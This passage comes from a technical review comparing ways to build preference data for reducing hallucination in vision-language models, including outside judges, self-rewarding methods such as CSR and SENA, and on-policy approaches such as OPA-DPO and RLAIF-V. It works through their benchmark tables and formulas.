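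| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward, 7B | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 50.2 |
| CAREVL, 11B | 76.7 | 68.8 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward, 7B | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 81.5 | 94.2 | 60.4 | 76.3 |

The specialised judges do best where they have the most relevant training data. Omni-RewardModel-BT, from Jin and colleagues, was trained on data that included 83,000 pairs made to reduce hallucination, and it scores far above GPT-4o on hallucination. None of the four specialised judges matches GPT-4o on reasoning. MM-RLHF-Reward learned from the human rankings in MM-RLHF but did no better overall than guessing, so human labels alone do not guarantee a judge that works on unfamiliar pairs.

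Newer results also suggest that training matters more than size. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a 4B reward model that scores several responses at once and has the highest average score of any open model across six benchmarks. Its base model, Molmo2, averaged 59.7% at 4B and 60.5% at 8B without such training.

### Dependence on the teacher

A model trained on another model's labels also learns from the wrong ones. If GPT-4V often overlooks small clocks, a larger dataset contains more pairs that reward answers denying the clocks are there, and these mistakes do not average out as random ones would. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL 7B directly on GPT-4o's unfiltered choices, and it scored 49.8% on VL-RewardBench. Filtering the choices raised the score to 54.3%, and later training on doubtful pairs raised it to 67.8%.

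Filtering with a text-only model also misses errors, because the model can only check what the caption mentions. Dai and colleagues suspect that this left too few reliable reasoning examples, which would explain the weak reasoning scores. Giving the teacher better information, as Xiao and colleagues did with lists of objects, addresses the problem closer to its source.

Relying on a proprietary provider is a practical weakness. The provider can raise prices, withdraw a model or change how it behaves, and a developer may be unable to send it private images. Amirloo and colleagues note that access to a strong judge is not guaranteed. Open models reduce these risks. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the open Gemma-3 27B scored 65.1% overall, just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RLAIF-V uses open models to judge a target model's own responses. Once trained, CAREVL and the detector can also run without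 a provider, but both needed GPT-4-class models for their first labels.

The teacher's ability may also limit what the target model can learn, but not strictly, because a judge can recognise a good response that it did not write. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 7B on preferred responses from GPT-4V alone, then from the weaker LLaVA-1.5 alone, with GPT-4 adding errors to make the rejected versions. The resulting models scored almost the same on their version of MMHal-Bench, at 3.02 and 3.01. GPT-4V's ratings had helped to select the responses, so the result shows only that the target model did not need GPT-4V's wording.

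A student model can outperform its teacher on a narrow task. On a hallucination test that Xiao and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4V caught nearly every hallucinated passage, but only 60% of the passages it flagged contained hallucinations. Their detector caught 89% of the hallucinated passages, and 88% of those it flagged were correct detections. One probable reason is that the detector was trained partly on labels GPT-4 made with access to the object lists.

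Such gains depend on extra information or careful filtering, and they have been mainly in spotting visible errors. The specialised judges remained below GPT-4o on reasoning. A teacher is less useful when the target model is already as capable as any available judge, unless the teacher can check something the target model cannot.

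## The case for letting the model reward itself

The target model can judge its own responses even when no better judge is available. This requires only computing time, and private images never leave the developer. The model can judge new responses after every round of training, so the preference pairs stay up to date. Both responses in a pair are also in the model's own wording, so neither can be recognised by an editor's style.

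The case for self-rewarding assumes that a model can recognise a good response more reliably than it can write one. If it can't, its judgments will mostly repeat the preferences that produced its mistakes.

### The original method for text

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the idea its standard form, using Llama 2 70B, a text-only model from 2023. They argued that human preference data limits a model to what people can judge, and that a reward model frozen before training can't improve along with the model it trains. They therefore had one model both write responses and score them.

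Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score several responses to a prompt and explain its scores. They kept only the scores that ranked the responses in the same order as humans had.

In the self-rewarding loop that followed, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The target model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored every response three times on a five-point scale, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless the scores were equal. DPO on 3,964 pairs produced the next model, which wrote and judged 6,942 pairs for the following round.

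GPT-4 compared successive models on 256 prompts. The model from the first self-rewarding round won 55.5% of its comparisons with its predecessor and lost 11.7%. The second round's model won 47.7% of its comparisons with the first round's and lost 12.5%. Responses more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which may explain some of the wins, because judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The models improved least at mathematics and reasoning. Adding only the high-scoring responses as examples to imitate didn't help, so the rejected responses were necessary too.

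Self-rewarding also made the model a slightly better judge. Before it saw any judging examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two self-rewarding rounds raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Human rankings thus contributed far more to its judgment than self-training did. The wording of the instructions also mattered. With a different five-point scale, the model without judging examples agreed with human rankings on only 26.6% of pairs.

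Yuan and colleagues tested one model for a few rounds and expected the improvement to level off. A model can also get worse if it keeps rewarding its own mistakes.

### Why images make self-reward riskier

A text-only judge receives the whole question and response as text, the form it handles best. A vision-language model judging its own response has to process the image again, using the same encoder and attention it used when writing. If it wrote "a tennis ball" because balls often appear with dogs, the same association can lead it to judge the phrase correct. Zhou and colleagues give this as their reason for not simply copying the text method. GPT-4V and human annotators also misread images, but their mistakes are less likely to coincide with the target model's.

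The danger is easiest to see when the self-reward is a probability. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study of text models, analyses the reward

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at round $t$. This rewards whatever the model already finds plausible. It can work well when the most plausible answer is usually the right one, and some experiments on text reasoning have found it better than a trained reward model.

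In the invented example of the sleeping dog, however, the model gave the true sentence about an armchair a log-probability of −14 and the false one about a tennis ball −12. Those numbers are now the rewards, so the false sentence becomes the preferred response and DPO makes it even more likely. A pair chosen this way always has a positive likelihood gap, so it reflects the model's own preferences and can only strengthen them, whereas a human correction can reverse them.

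One remedy is to compare the response's probability under the model with its probability under an earlier version of the model. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a text response by how much fine-tuning on good examples has raised its log-probability. The reward then reflects what the model learned from the examples rather than general plausibility, but someone has to supply the examples.

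### Calibrated Self-Rewarding, step by step

Zhou and colleagues kept the probability as a self-reward and added a score that depends on the image. Their method, Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), uses about 13,000 images and prompts from LLaVA's training data, so LLaVA-1.5 has already trained on answers to them. The prompts ask for detailed descriptions or for reasoning about the picture.

The model builds its responses one sentence at a time, using sentence-level beam search. It first writes several candidates for the opening sentence, with a penalty that keeps them from being too similar. Each candidate is scored, and the model writes several continuations of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. This repeats until the responses are complete. The low-scoring sentences are kept because they provide material for the rejected response.

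The score of a sentence $s$ has two parts:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid m, q, s_{<i}), \qquad R_I(s) = \max\big(100 \cos(\mathcal{F}_I(m), \mathcal{F}_T(s)),\, 0\big)$$

$R_T$ is the self-reward. It multiplies the probabilities that the target model gives to the sentence's $N$ tokens, each one given the image $m$, the prompt $q$ and all the text before it. $R_I$ is the CLIP score. CLIP has one encoder for images, $\mathcal{F}_I$, and one for text, $\mathcal{F}_T$. Each turns its input into a vector, and the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The final score is a weighted sum,

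$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s),$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$ in the main experiments.

A response's total score is the sum of its sentence scores. For each prompt, the response with the highest total becomes the preferred one, and the response with the lowest total becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the previous round's model as the reference model. The new model generates and scores another set of responses to the same prompts. The main results come after three rounds.

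The dog example, whose numbers are all invented, shows how the scoring works. The log-probabilities of −14 and −12 correspond to probabilities of about 0.0000008 for the true sentence and 0.000006 for the false one. Suppose the CLIP cosines are 0.31 and 0.28, giving CLIP scores of 31 and 28. The weighted sums are then 27.9 and 25.2, so the true sentence scores higher. The self-reward adds less than a millionth of a point to either sum. Even with a CLIP weight of 0.1, the sums would be 3.1 and 2.8, and the true sentence would still score higher.

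The printed formulas put the two scores on such different scales that the self-reward would almost never affect the outcome. The actual calculation must have been different, because Zhou and colleagues report average rewards of 0.455 to 0.507 for whole responses, whereas the printed formulas would give 27 for a single sentence with a typical CLIP cosine of about 0.3. They also found that changing the CLIP weight greatly affected the results, which could hardly happen with those formulas. They most likely rescaled the two scores to similar ranges before adding them, but the paper does not describe this step.

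The weight does matter when the scales are comparable. For example, after rescaling, the true sentence might have a CLIP score of 0.6 and a self-reward of 0.4, while the false sentence has a CLIP score of 0.5 and a self-reward of 0.6.

| CLIP weight | True sentence (armchair) | False sentence (tennis ball) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.59 | False |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
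| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.51 | True |

The model's preference for the tennis ball is stronger than CLIP's preference for the armchair, so only a high CLIP weight gives the right answer.

### How much of CSR is self-reward?

In CSR, the target model writes every response, but CLIP's score counts for most of the reward. CLIP is a separate model, though not a fully independent one, because LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP image encoder. If that encoder loses a small detail, neither the model nor the CLIP score can recover it. CLIP does add a text encoder, which was trained to match captions to images.

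Zhou and colleagues varied the CLIP weight for LLaVA-1.5 7B, a 2023 model. The average in the table combines twelve scores on a 100-point scale, with the CHAIR scores reversed so that higher is better. The averages for weights of 0.1 and 0.5 follow from the individual scores they report.

| CLIP weight | Average | $\text{CHAIR}_S$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.61 | 48.8 |
| 0 (self-reward only) | 68.46 | not given |
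| 0.1 | 69.31 | 40.8 |
| 0.5 | 70.77 | 28.2 |
| 0.9 | 72.39 | 21.0 |
| 1 (CLIP only) | 67.49 | not given |

Raising the CLIP weight from 0.1 to 0.9 nearly halved $\text{CHAIR}_S$. The two CHAIR scores account for about 2 of the roughly 3 points gained in the average score, so the CLIP score mainly helps the model name the right objects. The individual scores for a weight of 0.9 average 72.09, not the printed 72.39, but the difference doesn't change this pattern.

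The last row is the best evidence for the self-reward. Removing it lowered the score by nearly five points, although it had only a tenth of the weight, and left the model only slightly better than before training. This may be because CLIP alone gives higher scores to sentences that list visible things in awkward or repetitive language, and the model's own probabilities rule these out. If so, the self-reward would check fluency, while CLIP would check the sentences against the picture.

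The results for the 13B model support the self-reward less strongly. Training with the self-reward alone barely changed the model's average, from 68.08 to 68.12. CLIP alone raised it to 69.23, and the combination again did best, at 71.95. Zhou and colleagues give no error ranges for these averages and don't break down the results for either score used alone, so it is hard to tell whether the large benefit of combining them is reliable.

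Later rounds contributed fairly little. For the 7B model, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell from 48.8% to 26.6% in the first round, to 23.0% and 21.0% in the next two, and to 18.3% after two more. About four-fifths of the three-round gain on the overall average came from the first round, in which the original model judged its own responses. The model's becoming a better judge of itself therefore explains only a small part of CSR's results.

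Shorter descriptions alone don't explain the improvement. The 7B model's descriptions became about 6% shorter over three rounds, but the 13B model's became 20% longer while its $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell from 48.3% to 28.0%. The method, as described, adds up sentence scores, which may encourage longer responses because each extra sentence can raise the total.

A sentence's probability may also be a poor form of self-reward. Zhou and colleagues instead asked LLaVA-1.5 directly which of two of its own responses was better. Without any CLIP score, this reduced the 7B model's $\text{CHAIR}_S$ to 24.0%, close to CSR's 21.0% and far below the 40.8% that CSR reached with a CLIP weight of 0.1.

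Amirloo and colleagues had less success with a similar approach on LLaVA-1.6 7B, a model from early 2024. During training, the model judged pairs of its own new responses. Its score on their version of MMHal-Bench barely changed (2.75 to 2.72), and its MM-Vet score fell from 43.9 to 40.7. When a 34B model judged instead, the scores were 2.94 and 43.3. MMHal-Bench contains varied questions, while CHAIR covers only objects in descriptions, so self-judging may help with common objects and do little for harder questions. The two experiments also differ in their prompts and training.

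### What the CSR theorem proves

Zhou and colleagues also prove, for a much simplified version of the problem, that adding the CLIP score can improve the trained model.

In this analysis, images and sentences are lists of continuous numbers, each containing a few hidden signals plus noise. Data is unlimited, so CLIP recovers the signals. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the image and the prompt, plus noise. The model's response has the same form, and its self-reward falls as it moves away from the model's average response. The preferred response is the best of all possible responses, not just of a few candidates, and the model learns to reproduce it exactly. A response's quality is how well it predicts an outcome that depends on the correct answer.

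The argument relies mainly on two more assumptions. The correct answer depends much more on the image than on the prompt, and the opposite is true of the model's response.

If $c$ is the weight of the CLIP score, the preferred response under these assumptions is

$$y_w = V_1 m + V_2 q + \frac{c}{2(1-c)}\, U U^{\top} m.$$

The matrices $V_1$ and $V_2$ describe how the model uses the image $m$ and the prompt $q$, so the first two terms are its average response. The last term is the part of the image that CLIP captures, and it grows with $c$. (The published proof leaves out the 2 in the denominator, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) By assumption, the model uses the image too little, so adding some of the image brings its response closer to the correct answer.

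The theorem reverses the algorithm's definition of $\lambda$, which is the weight of the CLIP score, so $\lambda = 1$ means the self-reward alone in the theorem rather than CLIP alone. The proof therefore compares CSR with the self-reward alone, though a reader using the algorithm's definition would think it compares CSR with CLIP alone.

With the meaning corrected, the conclusion is that some weight on CLIP is better than none. This supports adding an outside judge to a model that neglects images, but not keeping the self-reward. It also doesn't establish how much weight CLIP should have or what happens when CLIP is wrong.

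### Giving the model the answer

Showing a self-judging model a correct answer is another way to keep it from ignoring the picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present SIMA, which they describe as free of external models and data, in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*. The model writes two responses to each of 17,000 prompts from its own training set, one by always taking the most probable next token and one with some randomness. It then chooses the better response.

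To make that choice, the model receives the image, the question, both responses and the reference answer from the training set. It also receives instructions to compare how accurately each response describes objects, their relationships and their attributes, with two worked examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues consider the reference answer necessary, and argue that using it is justified because the model has already trained on it.

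SIMA therefore needs no new outside data, but it still depends on existing data from outside, such as the answers GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA's training. The model can judge its own responses by comparing them with these answers, and may hardly need the image.

In a comparison from the same work, the reference answer is instead the preferred response and the model's own answer is the rejected one. The table gives $\text{CHAIR}_S$ in per cent for three models from 2023.

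| Model | Before training | Reference answer as preferred response | SIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.8 | 47.3 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 48.6 | 47.2 | 45.8 |
| VILA 7B | 34.7 | 32.4 | 28.4 |

The same reference answers helped more as a guide for judging responses than as text to imitate. This supports training on responses the target model wrote, but it can't show that the model judges well without reference answers. The advantage was also small for the 13B model.

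Newer work instead uses the correct answer to check the model's description of the image. In *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a description of the image, then its reasoning, and then a final answer. The same model then answers again without the image, using only the question and its description. If the second answer is correct, the description earns a reward, because it evidently contained the information the question required.

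This method tests whether the model can answer a question from its own description, so the model doesn't have to judge the description's quality, which it may do badly. The test is imperfect because the model may guess correctly from a poor description, and false details that are irrelevant to the question don't lower the reward.

*Vision-SR1* uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, with one reward for the first answer and another for the description. Both rewards require a known correct answer, and the training set contains about 47,000 questions with such answers, drawn from 24 existing datasets. The method needs no outside judge of the description, but it still relies on a large amount of outside labelling.

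Li, Yu and colleagues compared it with training that rewarded only the final answer, using the same questions. The table shows the average scores of three models from 2025 over seven tests of visual understanding, mathematics and hallucination.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | With self-reward for the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
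| MiMo-VL 7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, rewarding correct answers produced most of the improvement, and the self-reward added less than two points. For MiMo-VL, the self-reward added more than the answer reward did. The 7B Qwen model's score on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination with yes/no questions, rose from 51.7 to 66.6 with the answer reward and to 68.9 with both rewards.

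If the self-reward works as intended, the model should also give fewer correct answers with inadequate descriptions. Descriptions were judged by whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer the questions from them. In the 3B Qwen model, the average rate of such answers over the seven tests fell from 9.1% to 8.4% with the self-reward. In the 7B model, a simple average of the separate results gives 8.7% both with and without the self-reward, although the paper prints averages of 9.8% and 10.1%. The higher scores may therefore have come partly from something other than better descriptions.

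### Building the order into the pair

A model can also make its own preference pairs without judging the responses. If it writes one response under good conditions and another under bad ones, such as with the noisy images used in POVID, the first is probably better.

Amirloo and colleagues replaced the noise with Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling, which hides the image inside the network by blocking the model's attention to about 99% of the vectors that represent the image. The model then has to rely on its language habits. The preferred response is an existing reference answer. To produce the rejected one, the method cuts each sentence of that answer at a random point and has the model complete it. If the reference sentence in the dog example were cut after "beside", the model might well add "a tennis ball".

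Each new sentence starts from the correct text of the previous ones, so one mistake doesn't lead to a completely different description. For short answers that begin with "yes" or "no", the method swaps the word half the time. A separate model then compares the meaning of the two responses. If they are too similar, the target model tries again up to five times. If that fails, it writes a response without following the reference.

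Amirloo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.6 7B with 5,000 of POVID's images, prompts and preferred answers. The table again uses their version of MMHal-Bench, and the last column shows the share of known objects that the model mentions in its descriptions.

| Rejected responses | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
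| GPT-4V's edits | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| Masked image, written before training | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.58 |
| Masked image, written during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.09 |

The model's own errors were about as useful as GPT-4V's on the two hallucination tests, and more useful for producing full, helpful descriptions. On MMHal-Bench, they helped only when the model wrote them during training. This suggests that keeping the errors up to date matters, although the differences are small for a test of only 96 questions.

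GPT-4V can therefore be replaced as an editor, but the method still needs the reference answers and a model to compare meanings. The comparison model only filters out nearly identical pairs. The reference answers matter much more, because they supply the preferred response and most of the rejected one.

Tan, Cao and colleagues, in *Beyond Human Data* (2025), removed the reference answers too. Their method, SENA, starts with images alone. The target model writes a question about each image, checks whether the image contains the answer, and replaces the question if it doesn't. One rejected question asked for the name of a person in a photograph, which the image didn't show.

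The model then answers this question and a general request for a description. It rereads each answer alongside its own description and tries to improve the answer, and the improved version becomes the preferred response. Asked in one case which animals were in the forest, the model first answered "Giraffe", then added the zebras it had overlooked. The rejected response comes from a very noisy version of the image. Besides DPO, training uses a second loss that directly raises the probability of the improved description, to keep the model from lowering the DPO loss while attending less to the image.

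The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 7B, with 6,000 images in each round. In the basic version, the model doesn't check its questions or improve its answers, and training omits the second loss.

| Training | MMHal-Bench | AMBER, responses with any hallucination (%) | AMBER, objects covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 35.1 | 51.8 |
| Basic version, one round | 1.88 | 34.4 | 51.0 |
| Full method, one round | 2.28 | 25.2 | 51.6 |
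| Full method, two rounds | 2.40 | 23.3 | 50.6 |
| Full method, three rounds | 2.33 | 20.5 | 49.4 |

Pairs of answers to clear and noisy images hardly reduced hallucination by themselves. Each of the three additions, used alone, lowered the AMBER rate to between 30.4% and 31.4%, and combining them lowered it much further. In the later rounds, part of the improvement came from the model mentioning fewer objects.

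Tan and colleagues chose this design to make the preferred and rejected responses more distinct, because two randomly sampled answers were often too similar in quality to make a useful pair. Zhou and colleagues, however, saw easily distinguished pairs as a weakness of outside data. Both methods reduced hallucination, so the success of self-made pairs doesn't by itself show which view is right.

SENA comes closest to training without outside help, and it does this without having the model score or rank its responses. But its unlabeled images came from LLaVA-1.5's training data, so the model had already learned from outside questions and answers about the same images.

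## The case for the model's own responses with an outside judge

Sun and colleagues had crowdworkers choose only between answers that the target model had written. People who favour this arrangement accept part of the complaint about outside data, that responses written by others may teach a model little. But they see no harm in an outside judge as long as its choices are accurate.

In a variant, an outside editor writes the preferred response, but the target model is first trained until it could plausibly have written that response. Both versions aim for on-policy responses, meaning ones the reference model would produce with non-negligible probability.

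The variant exists because sampling alone can't provide a correct answer if the model never produces one. If every description the model writes of the sleeping dog includes a nonexistent tennis ball, only an editor can remove it.

### The argument from the penalty

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO can't teach a response that the reference model would almost never write. Their argument rests on the penalty in DPO's goal, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a given image and prompt, that divergence is

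$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses $y$. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ approaches zero while $\pi_\theta(y)$ stays above it, the term for $y$ grows without limit. No finite reward can make up for an infinite penalty, so the best model for this goal never writes $y$, however good a correction it is.

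This conclusion is strictly true only at a probability of zero, which real language models don't reach because their last step, the softmax function, gives every token, and therefore every response, a positive probability. Suppose an editor describes the dog with the sentence "A tan hound slumbers on a mat next to an easy chair", and the reference model gives it a log-probability of −40. If training made the model write this sentence one time in a hundred, its term in the sum would be about 0.35. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be only 0.035.

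The same goal determines how strongly judges must prefer a correction. For two responses to end up equally likely, their rewards must differ by $\beta$ times the original difference in their log-probabilities. The model's own true sentence started at −14 and the false one at −12, so the true one needs a reward 0.2 higher, which in the Bradley-Terry model means that judges prefer it 55% of the time. The editor's sentence needs a reward 2.8 higher, or a preference of 94%. Unfamiliar wording therefore requires much clearer preferences, but judges may well have clear preferences about plain factual errors.

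Being on-policy is thus a matter of degree. Yang and colleagues count a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds some small $\epsilon$. This threshold is hard to apply to long responses. If each token in a 100-token description had a 70% chance, the whole description has a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion, even if the model has just written it.

Yang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token to measure how likely LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, was to write 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily corrected. Ordinary DPO on the corrections hardly changed that likelihood. The average KL divergence per token between the 7B model before and after training was 0.039 with DPO and 0.371 with their own method.

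The measurement shows that DPO left the corrected text about as unlikely as before, but it doesn't show that the penalty was the cause. In their method, most of the change came from a supervised step whose peak learning rate was 20 times that of the DPO step. If the ordinary DPO run used the same low rate as the DPO step, the rate alone could explain much of the difference.

### Making the corrections familiar first

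The method of Yang and colleagues, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), keeps the editor and changes the reference model. It has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 writes responses to 4,800 prompts, with some randomness so that its typical errors appear.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, the response and a reference answer. It scores each sentence from 1 to 4 for accuracy, labels the type of error, and changes as little as possible to correct it.
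3. LLaVA-1.5 learns to imitate the corrected responses and the reference answers in two passes over the data. This supervised step uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.
4. The resulting model becomes both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, with LLaVA-1.5's original responses as the rejected ones.

After the third step, the corrections are no longer unusual text for the reference model, so DPO can raise their probability further with a smaller penalty.

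The DPO step also uses a more elaborate loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The first term compares the corrected response and the reference answer with the original response. The second compares an accurate response given the real image with the same response given a copy that has 30% of its pixels masked. This discourages the model from ignoring the image. The third keeps the accurate responses from becoming less likely, as they often do in ordinary DPO.

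Yang and colleagues also meant to focus the first term on the wrong sentences, but the weights printed in their paper favor the correct ones. A fully correct sentence has a weight of 2.5, and a completely wrong one has a weight of 1. This may be a misprint, and the weighting had little effect anyway.

The table compares versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B, including one trained with RLAIF-V, the best earlier method in their comparison.

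| Training | AMBER, responses with any hallucination (%) | AMBER, objects covered (%) | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object (%) | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 2.01 |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 examples | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 | 3.00 |
| OPA-DPO without the supervised step | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 | not given |
| Supervised step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 | 2.41 |
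| Full OPA-DPO, 4,800 examples | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 | 2.83 |

OPA-DPO's hallucination rate was lower than RLAIF-V's by 4.6 percentage points on AMBER and 3.0 on Object HalBench. The abstract reports these differences as 13.26% and 5.39% of the untrained model's rates. RLAIF-V scored better on MMHal-Bench and mentioned more of the objects in the images. OPA-DPO makes the model cautious. When the trained 13B model described a photograph of a young man on concrete steps looking at his phone, it left out the phone.

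The comparison of 4,800 examples with 16,000 also overstates OPA-DPO's data efficiency. OPA-DPO took its prompts and reference answers from RLAIF-V's dataset, where the reference answers were the preferred responses, so a judge had already done some of the selection before GPT-4V made its corrections. Each OPA-DPO example also yields two text comparisons instead of one.

The rows with and without the supervised step are better evidence for the on-policy argument, because they use the same examples. Skipping the step nearly doubled the hallucination rate on AMBER in the 7B model and raised it from 12.8% to 27.5% in the 13B model. But the supervised step also teaches the model accurate descriptions, and by itself it removed about a third of the responses with hallucinations on AMBER, so the improvement may just come from combining two useful kinds of training. A fairer test would give two versions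 of a model a supervised step on equally accurate text, but include the corrections for only one of them.

### Replacing the preferred response

RLAIF-V avoids unfamiliar wording by leaving the target model's responses unedited. The model writes several responses to the same image and prompt with identical settings, so they differ only by chance. A larger open model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, then checks each response claim by claim, and the response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt, and discard pairs with very short preferred responses until the preferred and rejected responses differ by less than a word in average length. They repeat the process for four rounds of 4,000 prompts, each time with the newest version of the target model.

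They also tested directly whether the writer matters. Using the prompts from RLHF-V, they trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on three sets of pairs.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object (%) | AMBER, accuracy on yes/no questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | – | 54.5 | 73.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 10.1 | 80.1 |
| Text corrected by people | LLaVA-1.5 | 25.7 | 73.3 |
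| Text corrected by people | Original text from other models | 28.5 | 76.4 |

Replacing only the preferred response with human-corrected text accounts for most of the difference in hallucinated objects, even though the corrected text was more accurate than the original. Training with these replacements did not improve accuracy on yes/no questions. The loss came from something about the wording rather than from human judgment, since the corrections improved the labels.

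Yu and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial patterns in the human text. If so, the reference model's probabilities don't explain the result. Under the on-policy argument, we would expect the same result because of those probabilities. The test can't separate the two explanations, because the human-corrected text differed in style and was probably also less likely under LLaVA-1.5.

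We can also learn little from the 28.5% about human corrections of a model's own errors, because other models wrote all the original responses (39% came from Muffin and 29% from the first LLaVA). Yu and colleagues think Muffin and the first LLaVA hallucinate differently from LLaVA-1.5, based on scores for the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. Neither model's scores correlated with LLaVA-1.5's across the types (−0.09 and −0.08), but each type has only 12 questions, so this is weak evidence.

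The model's own responses also did better in a broader comparison. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated an object in 37.9% of its responses after training on pairs from VLFeedback, whose responses came from twelve models, and in 20.6% after training on the same amount of data from RLAIF-V. People agreed with the order of 92% of the VLFeedback pairs and 97% of the RLAIF-V pairs, so label quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

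### Pairs that another model wrote

Another result from *RLAIF-V* is hard to reconcile with a strict on-policy rule. Yu and colleagues used OmniLMM 12B, an open model from 2024, to generate and label a set of responses. They used the preference pairs from its first round to train LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2. None of these four models had generated the responses, yet training on the pairs reduced their hallucinations, sometimes by more than it reduced OmniLMM's.

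The larger reductions don't mean that the pairs suited the other models better. LLaVA-1.5 7B had much more room to improve, since 54.5% of its responses on Object HalBench initially contained a hallucinated object, compared with 19.4% of OmniLMM's. The two models' scores also varied similarly across the MMHal-Bench question types, with a correlation of 0.81. OmniLMM's responses may have contained many of the errors that LLaVA-1.5 makes, in wording that LLaVA-1.5 might well have used.

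Another possibility is that both responses in a pair should come from the same writer, no matter who. The style of OmniLMM's pairs doesn't reveal which response is better, so a model has to learn from the content. A difference in style would also explain why human text worked badly next to LLaVA-1.5's own responses. But it doesn't explain the last row of the replacement test, where the two texts shared most of their wording and the rate of hallucinated objects was still the highest of the three. The relevance of the errors probably matters too.

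Apple's study of preference data gives some support to the idea of a shared writer. When Amirloo and colleagues made rejected responses by adding errors to the preferred ones, using GPT-4V or the weaker LLaVA-1.5 as the writer gave about the same results on their version of MMHal-Bench. LLaVA-1.5 gave slightly better results on LLaVA-Bench (88.6 against 86.8) and MM-Vet (42.2 against 40.1), while GPT-4V gave better results on the original MMHal-Bench (3.30 against 3.03).

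These differences are too small to show that familiar wording helps, but they do show that a strong outside writer did little harm when both responses had almost the same text. The harm was large in Yu and colleagues' replacement test, where only one of the two responses had the outside wording.

Corrections from outside the model can also add something that its own samples lack. Yu and colleagues reduced hallucination on Object HalBench more by combining RLAIF-V's pairs with RLHF-V's human corrections than by using RLAIF-V's pairs alone.

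### Stored and fresh pairs

If on-policy responses are better, a model should learn most from pairs it writes during training. Amirloo and colleagues tested this by comparing stored pairs with fresh ones on the same images and prompts. For the fresh pairs, LLaVA-1.6 7B wrote two responses and LLaVA-1.6 34B chose between them. The 34B model judged existing data reasonably well, choosing the right response in 94% of unseen RLHF-V pairs and 99% of unseen POVID pairs.

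They also tried a mixture that used a stored pair or a fresh one with equal probability at each step. The MMHal-Bench scores in the table are from their version of the test. The last column shows the share of known objects that the model mentions in its descriptions.

| Source of prompts | Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
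| POVID | Stored | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID | Fresh | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5 |
| POVID | Mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| RLHF-V | Stored | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | Fresh | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 41.0 | 68.1 |
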